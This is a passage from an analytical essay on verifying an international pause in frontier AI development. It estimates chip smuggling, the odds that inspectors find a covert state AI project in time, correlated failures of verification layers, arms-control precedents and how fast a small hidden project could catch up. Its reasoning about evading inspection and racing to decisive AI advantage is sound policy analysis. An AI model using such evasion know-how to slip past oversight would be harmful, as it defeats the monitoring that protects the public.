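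American enforcement could also improve. CNAS (2025) suggests requiring chip owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of importing more. It also proposes that the Commerce Department work with the intelligence agencies to gather data on the scale of smuggling and who does it. If the government adopted both measures well before 2029, investigators would start with much better records than they have today.

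However, a signatory also has advantages that smugglers lack. Smugglers have to get chips out of a supply chain that the United States polices, whereas a signatory already owns most of the chips it might hide. China also designs and manufactures some of its own chips, which American sales records would not cover. A government has more money than a grey-market vendor and can order people to keep quiet.

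Some of the buyers so far have been part of the Chinese state. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and found that the People's Liberation Army was still acquiring restricted chips years after the controls began, through a supply network that included 374 companies. An outside data firm could read these records, which suggests that the buyers were not trying very hard to hide, and they would try harder with a treaty at stake.

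Evasion also responds to incentives. Epoch AI estimates that chip smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because new American restrictions made it more profitable. A pause would make unmonitored chips even more valuable, at least to a government that wanted to break it.

I find unreliable records more worrying than any of these. Plan A's investigators would trace chips through customer records, but smuggling makes those records wrong. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. An inspector with those two numbers would know that about 50,000 processors were unaccounted for, but not where they were.

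If all 660,000 H100e that smugglers have already moved were still working and undeclared in 2029, they would make up 0.33% of a world stock of 200 million, which is more than the entire covert project in Plan A's branch. If smuggled chips instead stayed at 3% of the world's stock, they would total 6 million H100e in 2029. Inspectors would have to find three-quarters of them to bring the hidden stock down to the supplement's median.

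Smuggling may not keep pace. Epoch AI notes that the United States has since, on paper, loosened its controls, and that authorities have recently disrupted several large smuggling operations.

Chips outside China complicate the count further. Asia Times relays a New York Times report that Aivres, a Californian server maker, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and that Chinese customers ultimately used the servers. Epoch AI does not count chips that Chinese customers use in foreign data centres, because American rules generally allow this use. A pause agreement would have to account for these chips. If it began with only the United States and China, inspectors would need permission from the countries that host the servers.

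All these estimates concern China, but a pause would bind the United States too. American companies own much more compute. Epoch AI compares its estimate of 660,000 H100e to the holdings of just one of them, xAI. If Chinese inspectors missed the same percentage of American companies' chips, they would miss many more chips.

For a well-run agreement, 0.1% to 1.4% is a reasonable range for a risk estimate. For an agreement with untested enforcement, the range should extend to at least the 2% or 3% that smugglers have already reached. If there is an even chance that enforcement is competent, and China hides 0.75% of the world's compute under competent enforcement and 2.2% otherwise, the average is about 1.5%. Astral Codex Ten uses the same figure, but as the most that China could hide.

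## How likely is a hidden project to be found in time?

A government that hides chips still has to use them, and every month of use gives the other parties a chance to notice. To estimate the risk, an analyst needs the probability that someone finds the project while the other parties can still respond. The probability that someone finds it eventually is much higher, but of little use here.

In an example from Gan's model, two countries agree to pause for 24 months, and the follower starts cheating in month 12 and catches up with the leader 8.61 months later. Inspectors who discover the project ten months after the cheating starts have met a one-year standard, which was good enough at the start of the pause, but the follower is already ahead. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it catches a banned training run only after the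 developer has trained and copied the model.

The response window is the time a complying party has to answer a breach before it loses its position. It has to cover judging the breach and preparing a response, as well as detecting it. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, then a proposed treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment treated collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. For AI, the judging could be slow. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect some signs of a breach to be ambiguous. They suggest that inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate, and then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers. If all this takes three months, a 12-month window leaves nine months for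 detection. Gan's main example assumes that responding takes no time.

### The chance of a finding before the deadline

The simplest model gives a hidden project the same risk of discovery every month. If m is the average number of findings per month and T is the number of months available, then

probability of detection in time = 1 − e^(−mT)

In Gan's main example, the monthly detection rate m is 0.0319, the rate needed to deter the follower under the paper's illustrative payoffs. Over a 12-month window, mT is 0.383 and the probability of detection is about 32%. Inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a project. They would have a 98% chance of finding one that ran for ten years, but that figure is misleading when they need to find it within 12 months.

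The time available for detection also shrinks during Gan's pause, because computing power keeps growing and so a cheat catches up faster. With m still at 0.0319, the chance of detection in time falls to 24% for a breach that starts in month 12 and to 17% for one that starts in month 24, when only 5.74 months are available. A 90% chance would require a rate of 0.19 a month at the start of the pause, six times Gan's figure, and 0.40 a month by month 24.

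The constant rate is a simplification. A project may attract little attention while it is small and much more once it begins a large training run. If the monthly rate is zero for the first six months of the window and 0.0638 for the last six, the chance of a finding within 12 months is still 32%. But if the response takes three months, only findings in the first nine months leave enough time, and the chance of one is 17%, compared with 25% under a constant rate.

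Nobody knows the monthly detection rate, m, for an AI agreement, and using a single best guess makes detection look more likely than it is. Suppose m is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01. The average rate, 0.055, implies a 48% chance of detection within a year, but the correct figure is 41%, the average of the 70% and 11% chances that the two rates imply. If a project does exist and inspectors have found nothing after a year, the lower rate is then three times as likely as the higher one.

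### Several layers of inspection

Inspectors would use several methods. Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, propose six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also argue for combining methods, so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another.

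If p is a layer's chance of finding the project within the window, the chance that it misses is 1 − p. When the layers are independent, multiplying the misses together gives the chance that they all fail, so

probability that at least one layer succeeds = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

where ∏ means "multiply over all the layers". Take six layers with a 30% chance each, which is an invented figure. They all miss 0.7^6 of the time, or about 12%, so together they find the project 88% of the time. Six mediocre methods seem to make one good one.

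That result assumes that the layers succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that half of all hidden projects are careless and half are careful, and that each layer has a 50% chance of finding a careless project but only a 10% chance of finding a careful one. Each layer still finds 30% of projects on average, but the six layers together now find 98% of the careless projects and 47% of the careful ones, or 73% overall. A great power that broke a treaty of this importance would probably be careful, so 47% is the more relevant number. In the worst case, any project that evades one layer evades them all, so six layers find no more projects than one.

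There are good reasons to expect methods of detecting a hidden AI project to fail together. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and much of intelligence work all depend on insiders talking. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, so a conventional project has many people who might talk. If AI systems take over most of the engineering, a project will need fewer people, and all three methods will get weaker at once. Better algorithms also weaken methods that look for large amounts of computing, because a violator needs less of it.

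Layers can also strengthen each other. Baker and colleagues point out that tampering with a technical safeguard requires people, and a whistleblower programme might reach them. Such a programme therefore makes the technical layers less likely to fail.

The formula also assumes that every layer could detect the same breach. A power meter on a declared data centre might reveal a secret training run inside it, but it can't detect one at a site the inspectors don't know about. A violator needs only one route and will presumably choose the one with the least chance of discovery. Baker and colleagues therefore say that a regime detects violations about as well as its weakest part does. If inspectors would catch 95% of breaches at declared sites and 40% of hidden clusters, an analyst should use a figure close to 40%.

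### What experts claim for each method

Most published assessments of AI verification address whether a method is feasible and how long it would take to develop. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. That effort would include installing special hardware in data centres and building a data centre that both sides can verify. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

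The United Nations brief on verification reports that experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to develop hardware that rival states could use to check on each other. The most optimistic estimate is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is "total impossibility".

| Method | Available now? | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
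| Counting chips in declared data centres | Yes, if the host state grants access | Inspectors could start immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Tracing chips from the factory onwards | Partly, since existing chips are harder to trace | More reliable than searching for secret data centres, according to the same survey |
| Chips that report their own location | No, they probably need better protection against tampering | Inspectors might not need physical access |
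| Sensors and data taps attached to chips | No, and precise checks could take millions of devices | Baker and colleagues expect sizeable margins of error |
| Security features inside chips | Partly, but existing ones may not withstand a state | Potentially the smallest margins of error, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Yes | "Likely to be effective" in the *Mechanisms* survey, "unclear effectiveness" for Baker and colleagues |
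| National intelligence | Yes | "Unclear effectiveness" for Baker and colleagues |

A covert project would try to stay out of declared data centres, so much of the technology in the table affects it only indirectly, by making declared chips harder to divert. The main ways to find the project itself would be chip tracing, intelligence and insiders. Harack and colleagues think intelligence can give a broad picture of another state's activity, such as its investment in power and computing, but is of limited use for learning what its computers are doing. Wasil and colleagues say rough measurements of energy use may reveal only large violations.

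Everything in the table's last column is a judgement. Baker and colleagues drew on existing literature, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 promising ways to verify limits on research, including a group aimed at covert projects, and ranks them by an "informal assessment" of costs and benefits. Plan A's figure of 98.5% for traceable chips, as reported by Astral Codex Ten, is also an estimate.

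Some of the older methods have worked in real cases. Wasil and colleagues describe three whistleblowers who revealed that the American bank Merrill Lynch was misusing up to $58 billion of customer funds a day. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. The case shows that insiders sometimes talk when the law protects and pays them, but not how many kept quiet about other frauds. An engineer who reported a secret state project to foreign inspectors would also be taking a much greater risk.

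A better source of numbers would be trials in which one team tries to break the rules and another tries to catch it. Wasil et al. and Baker et al. both call for such adversarial testing. Daley wants the teams to agree on the threat beforehand, let others replicate the work and publish uncertainty ranges, while keeping sensitive methods secret. The nuclear precedent was slow, with an international Group of Scientific Experts spending two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system.

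MIRI's researchers are more optimistic. In response to the objection that China would sign an agreement and then cheat, they argue that governments that shared their fear of superintelligence would accept very intrusive checks, including auditors stationed inside AI companies, much as American nuclear plants have resident government inspectors. They expect verifiers with that much access to locate the vast majority of existing chips and almost all new ones. They acknowledge that checks on research are less developed, and that verification would become harder if AI systems could do the research themselves.

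Their reply is strongest for a government that is unlikely to cheat anyway. A state terrified of superintelligence will admit inspectors and has little reason to build one in secret. The objection concerns a state that signed under pressure, or whose leaders think the danger is exaggerated. Such a state would also bargain for weaker inspections, so the states most tempted to cheat may be the hardest to catch.

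### How long did past breaches stay hidden?

Arms control provides real cases of states cheating, although the weapons involved differ from AI in important ways. The table gives approximate dates for four programmes that governments concealed.

| Programme | Start | Disclosure | Delay | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975, when the treaty banning them took effect | October 1989 | 14 years | A senior scientist defected to Britain |
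| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 1982 | Mid-1991 | 9 years | Inspections after the Gulf War |
| Iranian centrifuges, including the Natanz plant | 1985 | August 2002 | 17 years | An exiled opposition group named the site |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | About 2006 | September 2009 | 3 years | Western governments announced it |

The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme even though it was one of the three depositary states of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. Western governments had grounds for suspicion by April 1979, when anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised the outbreak publicly in 1980 but could not prove a violation, and the programme continued. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

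The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Its inspectors checked the material Iraq had declared, while Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium in other buildings at the same complex and elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council demanded much wider access, and inspectors uncovered the programme within months.

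The IAEA's detection targets are a poor guide to the chance of finding hidden projects. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) calibrates its model to an IAEA standard of about 90% detection for significant diversions of material, and infers from this that inspectors would miss about 10% of undeclared enrichment. But inspectors could have a 90% chance of noticing that declared uranium has gone missing and still have a very low chance of finding an undeclared plant. Similarly, an AI inspectorate could account for every chip on its list and still miss an unlisted cluster.

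The delay in detecting Iran's nuclear work depends heavily on when one starts counting. Iran later acknowledged centrifuge work going back to 1985, but the Natanz plant had been under construction for only about two years, and had not begun enriching uranium, when the opposition group named it. Western governments exposed the Fordow plant more than two years before it began enriching. By the standard that matters here, both plants were found in time, although the wider programme had stayed hidden for 17 years. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

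The four cases give a very rough detection rate of about 0.008 a month (four disclosures in 43 programme-years), or a 9% chance of detection in any 12 months. Counting Natanz from the start of construction raises that to 13%, still well below the 32% in Gan's example. Nuclear programmes take many years, so slow detection could still leave time to respond, but with a 12-month response window it is far more likely to come too late.

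An AI agreement could detect a hidden project faster than this. Two of the four delays arose under weak arrangements, with no inspectors in the Soviet case and inspectors limited to declared sites in Iraq. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. Under Plan A, both governments would look for hidden chips from the first day.

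States have largely kept some agreements. The United States and Russia met START's limits by the deadline in December 2001, and those of its successor, New START, by February 2018. New START allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. When Russia stopped participating in 2023, it announced the decision, so nobody had to detect it. But long-range missiles are easier to monitor than most things. Daley cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast large, fixed missile silos with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. Daley puts AI computing between the two. A big data centre is easy to see, but it can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next.

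All of this evidence has a selection problem because it omits undetected breaches, such as any banned programme that a state ran in the 1980s and quietly shut down. A programme that began before 2009 and is still secret today would have a longer delay than any in the table. The true average delay is therefore probably longer than the eleven years that these four cases suggest. The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because governments may settle quickly detected breaches in private, and the famous cases are famous partly because they lasted so long. Treaties with no known cheating don't resolve the question, since their records could reflect either honest parties or poor detection.

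If inspectors see only what a state declares, about 10% is a reasonable low estimate of the chance of finding a hidden project within 12 months. An estimate above 50% would be justified only if inspectors had wide access to undeclared sites and used methods that had survived adversarial testing.

### The cost of letting inspectors in

Wide access for inspectors is hard to negotiate. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the openness a state needs to prove its compliance can expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later war. A state may therefore reject inspections thorough enough to reassure the other side.

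Daley begins with an example from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. This was one of several disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

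An inspector checking the size of a training run might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Daley expects a cycle in which a state that fears spying gives inspectors less data, the other side becomes less certain and demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better AI analysis makes the problem worse, because the tools that find a hidden training run can also extract secrets from routine compliance records.

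Gan's game counts only the resources that each country spends on monitoring and leaves out this security cost. Adding it would reduce how much monitoring governments accept, which would lower m.

Engineers have proposed several ways to prove compliance while limiting what else inspectors learn. The United Nations brief describes confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result, but warns that it is probably not secure against every state. Sealed power meters and communication monitors reveal less, but they cannot show what a computer is calculating. The most sensitive checks could run in neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together. Daley suggests a general requirement, which he calls "filterability", that the inspected state be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed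 on. He cites work that measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but says that whether this would work against a hostile state remains conjecture.

Some checks are less revealing than others. Baker and colleagues consider a list of who owns chips, and where, to be much less sensitive than data on their use, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A pause that switched chips off would be easier to verify because inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips had no power, which reveals little. Most proposals let companies keep serving customers, which requires the harder checks on how chips are used.

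In the first years of a pause, before the protective hardware is ready, inspectors would have to rely on physical access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is optimistic about this because visits can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. But inspections would be at their most intrusive in these years, and the technology under development mostly protects secrets at declared data centres, whereas a search for a hidden project could mean asking to enter a military or intelligence site. A government might refuse even if it had no AI chips there.

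## How fast could a small hidden project advance?

The chance that inspectors find a hidden project in time depends on how fast the project advances. Finding it after three years is soon enough if it needs thirty years to build something dangerous, but too late if it needs two. The project's speed comes partly from research it runs on its own chips and partly from what it can copy.

### From a share of chips to a pace

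Models of AI development commonly make the pace of progress proportional to research compute raised to some power, ε. If a hidden project matches the leader in everything except chips, and has a share s of the leader's research compute, then

pace relative to the leader = s^ε

When ε is 1, a project with half the chips goes half as fast. Gan's model uses a square root, which means ε is 1/2. Small projects then lose much less speed than their size suggests, and one with a quarter of the chips goes half as fast.

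The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's compute. If the leader is assumed to have all of the world's compute, a hidden project of that size would move at about 3% to 12% of the leader's pace with ε at 1/2, and at 0.1% to 1.4% with ε at 1. Progress that takes a full-speed developer 12 months would take a project with 1.4% of the world's compute 8.5 years with ε at 1/2 (12 / 0.118 = 101 months) and 71 years with ε at 1.

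These figures overstate how much the agreement would slow a hidden project, because they treat the leading company as if it owned all the world's chips. Suppose instead that the leader has a quarter of them and spends half of its compute on capability research, as in Gan's model, while the hidden project spends all of its compute on research. A hidden project with 1.4% of the world's compute then has about 11% of the leader's research compute. With ε at 1/2, it runs at a third of the leader's pace and takes three years to make the progress the leader would make in 12 months.

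One of Plan A's authors prefers to compare the covert project with everyone else combined. In the scenario's branch, the project has 500,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the roughly 100 million in legal AI research. At that ratio, it would advance at 7% of the pace of legal research and take 14 years to cover the same stretch. This comparison makes sense if legal developers share their results, as Plan A requires, but much less if they compete in secret.

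Astral Codex Ten reports that, in the plan's own modelling, a military project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion (AI systems improving AI faster and faster) and gain a decisive advantage. The formula gives a similar figure, about 12 years, if the work would take 18 months at full speed and ε is 1/2.

### Evidence on the exponent

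No one has directly measured ε for a covert AI project, and Gan's value of 1/2 is an assumption. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson reports that the AI Futures Project expects each tenfold increase in compute to speed up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. That corresponds to an ε of about 0.7, which is less favourable to small projects than Gan's value.

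Historical data can suggest a much lower number. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses a simple economic model in which labour has an elasticity of 0.8, so 10% more labour produces about 8% more research. If compute is the only other input and the two elasticities add up to one, compute's elasticity is 0.2. A hidden project with 1.4% of the chips and a full-sized human staff would then run at 43% of the leader's pace.

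But that model applies when people do the research. AI researchers need chips to run on, so a project with few chips also has few researchers. Compute then supplies both of the model's inputs, and its exponent rises from 0.2 to 1. A covert project could therefore start with a fairly small handicap, while humans still do most of the research, and fall further behind as the leader automates.

A small project's speed also depends heavily on whether good researchers can make up for missing chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this from data on AI companies and gets opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so extra researchers could largely replace missing chips. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, so extra researchers are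 almost useless without more compute. In that case, a project short of chips would progress roughly in proportion to the chips it had. The paper describes its estimate as the first of its kind and limited by a lack of data.

Duplicated effort lowers ε. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter. Because researchers working in parallel tend to repeat each other's work, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. A large developer loses more to duplication than a small one.

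The table shows how long the 12-month stretch would take at a constant pace, with s measured against the leader's research compute.

| ε | Where the value comes from | s = 0.1% | s = 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Implied by *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, with a full human staff | 4 years | 2.3 years |
| 0.5 | Gan's assumption | 32 years | 8.5 years |
| 0.7 | Implied by Davidson's report of the AI Futures Project's view | 126 years | 20 years |
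| 1 | Progress in proportion to compute | 1,000 years | 71 years |

For a project that relies on automated research, values between 0.5 and 1 seem easiest to defend. Even within that narrower range, estimates for the largest project vary from under a decade to a human lifetime.

### What a follower can copy

The table assumes that the hidden project makes every advance itself. The project can advance much faster with diffusion, the spread of ideas, algorithms or models from the leading developer to others. The AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from using algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

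In Gan's model, the follower advances both through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a fraction δ of the gap to the leader each month. If the gap is G, the follower's speed is a + δG.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

The solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when G reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Let u stand for δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

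T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

The catch-up time is longer than the raw lead, which is the number of months by which the follower was trailing. Before the halt, a follower that kept pace with the leader was moving at a + δG₀, so the raw lead is G₀ / (a + δG₀). After the halt, the follower slows down because it has less and less left to copy. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would not slow down, so its catch-up time would equal the raw lead.

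The two times together reveal how much the follower was copying. Dividing one by the other gives

T* / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about 4–8 months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a six-month lead, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion then accounts for 80% (3.9/4.9) of the follower's initial speed. By this formula, the follower closes the first half of the gap in less than four months and needs another eight for the second half.

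Gan's full calibration, which lets research accelerate, gives 81%. That figure is implied by the model rather than measured, and it is sensitive to the AI Futures Project's judgements about the lead and the catch-up time. With the catch-up time still at 12 months, the simple formula gives 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month one.

China's chip supply gives some reason to doubt the 81%. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date, which is what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. But Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that China had about 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. With ε at 1/2, a 9% share gives 30% of the leader's pace. Gan also reports a variant in which the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace, diffusion provides 61% of the follower's initial progress, and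 the follower catches up in 9.1 months, about three months sooner than a government that planned on having a year to respond would expect.

### Can a small project copy as fast as a country?

Gan's follower has 1.7% of the leader's compute, close to the 1.4% held by the largest covert project in the AI Futures Project's range, so the two have about the same capacity for their own research. With the hidden project's smaller research capacity, a six-month lag and the same rate of diffusion, the constant-speed formula gives a catch-up time of about 13 months at 1.4% of the leader's compute and 22 months at 0.1%. Without diffusion, the same projects would need 4.2 and 16 years to cover six months of the leader's progress.

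The shorter times are probably too short. In Gan's equation, the amount a follower can copy doesn't depend on how many chips it has. This implies that a project with no chips would stay within about nine months of a leader that advanced at a steady speed. A real project needs compute both for distillation and for training a model with borrowed algorithms. A stolen or published model saves most of that work, but the project still needs chips to run it.

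Open-weight models are the easiest thing for a covert project to borrow, because anyone can download them. By one estimate, they were about six to eight months behind the leading closed models in September 2026, so a project could start about that far behind without training anything. If the pause lets slower companies catch up to the frozen frontier and publish their models' weights, that lag would fall towards zero.

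However, diffusion cannot take anyone past the frontier. In one of Gan's runs, the follower advances from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader waits. The follower passes the frozen frontier but then has only its own research to rely on. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert-level AI first, in month 39.6. Analysts therefore need separate estimates for the time to reach the paused frontier, which copying greatly shortens, and the time to reach something dangerous beyond it, where progress is slow and copying helps little.

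Security can slow diffusion by making copying harder. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Both delays are fairly small, given that either change would be a large policy achievement.

### Why the catch-up time shrinks during a pause

Even if a treaty freezes the gap between two countries, the time needed to close it can shrink because compute keeps growing. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it breaks the pause on the first day, 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 months if it waits two.

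With ε at 1/2, research capacity doubles every year, so the follower's own research speed, a, has doubled after 12 months and quadrupled after 24, which lowers the ratio u from 3.9 to 1.95 and then to about 1. Putting those values into the simple formula for T* gives 8.2 and 5.1 months, close to the results from Gan's full model. The catch-up time falls more slowly than the research speed rises because the follower copies no faster than before. For a follower that relied entirely on its own research, a two-year pause would cut the catch-up time by 72%, compared with 52% in the main calibration.

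This assumes that the violator can use the new chips. A government that switched its declared data centres back to training, openly or secretly, could use them, but a project that relied on chips hidden before the deal could not, as long as inspectors controlled the new supply. Gan calls the breach a secret advance, but the shrinking catch-up time fits a state that misuses its whole national stock of chips much better than one with a hidden cluster.

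Growth in the hidden stock also has a large effect on the longer stage from the Automated Coder to top-expert-level AI. By Gan's capability equation, a project that started with 1.4% of the leader's research compute would need 22 years to complete this stage if it never acquired another chip, but four if its stock doubled every six months. A project that started with 0.1% would need 83 years without growth and just under six with it. The starting share therefore matters much less if smuggling or secret production keeps the stock growing.

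Shorter catch-up times also make cheating more attractive, which affects whether the parties would keep the agreement in the first place.

### Should a pause limit chips or algorithms?

Plan A lets the world's legal compute grow but aims to slow algorithmic progress. One of its authors explains that algorithms, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. If new capabilities come from ever larger inspected data centres, a hidden project cannot easily copy them.

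Estimates of algorithmic progress show why it is a concern for the plan. Scher and colleagues put the yearly reduction in the compute needed for the same result at threefold, and a comparison of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, published in November 2025, suggests about 3.5-fold. At these rates, after four to four and a half years, a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e could match what all 200 million of the world's H100e could do at the start of 2029.

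Those rates may not apply to a small project. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that estimates of this kind assume that algorithmic progress is equally useful at every scale. Some improvements may help only in very large training runs. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement who largely agrees with the plan suggests that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If only a tenth of a threefold annual gain (on a logarithmic scale) reached a small project, its chips would become 12% more useful each year, and the same 1.5 million H100e would need more than forty years. The 90% figure is only a remark in a comment, but the calculation shows that the timeline depends heavily on this share, which the usual estimates leave out.

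Someone might also discover a far more efficient way for AI to learn. By one rough estimate, the human brain does about as much computing as one H100, so a hidden cluster might already have enough hardware for a very capable AI. A commenter in the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replied that architectural leaps that work with much less than frontier compute have been rare, and asked why they would become more likely under the plan. That is a reasonable answer for a pause of a few years, but over a decade or more, even a small annual chance of such a discovery would add up.

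Davidson argues that Plan A focuses on the wrong failure. He compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder, because the chips would be ready to use if the deal collapsed. By his account, the plan stops software progress from around 2030, while compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and about another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would originally have lasted a year would take two weeks after a collapse in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day after a collapse in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

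These numbers also depend on ε. If ε were 1/2, the speed-ups would be 10 and 100, and the year would shrink to about five weeks or four days. Governments would still have very little time to react.

Algorithms could also accumulate. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought notes that a defector could start using all the banned techniques almost at once. During the 2030s, more companies and countries would also gain enough chips and software for a fast takeoff, so the consortium would have more potential defectors to watch.

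The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with the stockpiled chips. If this worked, far fewer chips would be available for AI development after a pause collapsed. But it would have to work during a crisis, against a government that had just decided to keep its chips.

The alternative is to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve more slowly than they otherwise would. A contributor to Plan A calls this version "Plan A*" and thinks it would gain 15–30 years on its own in many cases. Kokotajlo replies that it is one of about five plans competitive with the one in the scenario, and another of the plan's authors has said it might be easier to enforce. But a covert project matters more when everyone else has fewer chips. A project with 100,000 hidden GPUs would have a trivial share of the compute in Plan A, but could be a serious rival in a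 world that had dismantled its chip industry.

Some readers would go further and keep new algorithms secret, with security clearances for researchers and penalties for leaks. Kokotajlo worries that this would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. Another reader points out that if Chinese and American officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either government could then run it in secret.

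Whether Plan A or a cap on chips is better depends on whether a hidden cluster or an open withdrawal is more likely. Plan A handles a hidden cluster fairly well, because the cluster's share of compute keeps shrinking, but it handles an open withdrawal badly, because the departing state takes a large and growing stock of chips with it. A cap on chips makes withdrawal less dangerous but lets better algorithms make a cluster that inspectors missed more capable. Arms-control treaties have suffered both failures, so an estimate that includes only covert projects will tend to favour Plan A's approach, and one that includes only withdrawal will tend to favour a cap on chips.

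### How close to danger should a pause stop?

If a pause begins when AI is more capable, any violator has less progress left to make and better AI to help with the research. In Gan's model, the last part of that progress is therefore much faster than the first, even for a project with few chips.

The table uses Gan's capability scale, on which 0 is the Automated Coder and 1 is top-expert-level AI. The hidden project starts at the pause level, with a fixed stock of chips equal to 1.4% of the leader's research compute at the start of takeoff. The project's times come from solving Gan's capability equation with no growth in compute.

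| Pause level | Time left for a full-speed developer | Time left for the hidden project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | 22 years |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 5.4 years |
| 0.8 | 3 weeks | 17 months |

At 0.8 on the scale, inspectors who need an average of 31 months to find a project, as in Gan's example, would usually be too late. At 0, they would have plenty of time even if hidden projects held 1.4% of the compute. Most of the danger in the model is in the upper half of the scale, so a violator would reach dangerous levels before these periods end.

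These times would apply only after a hidden project reached the pause level. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, the best models sit in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades. If that security held, a covert project would have to build its own model with its few chips, but even one leaked copy would let it start at the frontier.

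The deal's start date matters for the same reason. One of Plan A's authors says that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began at the Automated Coder or later, and that the scenario's start a year earlier looks very good by comparison. But the plan's pause comes at the very end of Gan's scale, and the model gives no estimate of how long a small project would take to get from there to superintelligence.

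Negotiators could define the pause by time instead of by capability. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, aimed to keep Iran at least one year away from having a bomb. An AI agreement could set its limit at a level from which a well-equipped violator would need two or three years to reach a dangerous system. Inspectors would have to lower the limit, or remove chips, whenever a better algorithm leaked. The range of values for ε makes any such limit uncertain, so a cautious agreement would aim for a breakout time much longer than governments need to respond.

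## Why would the parties keep the agreement?

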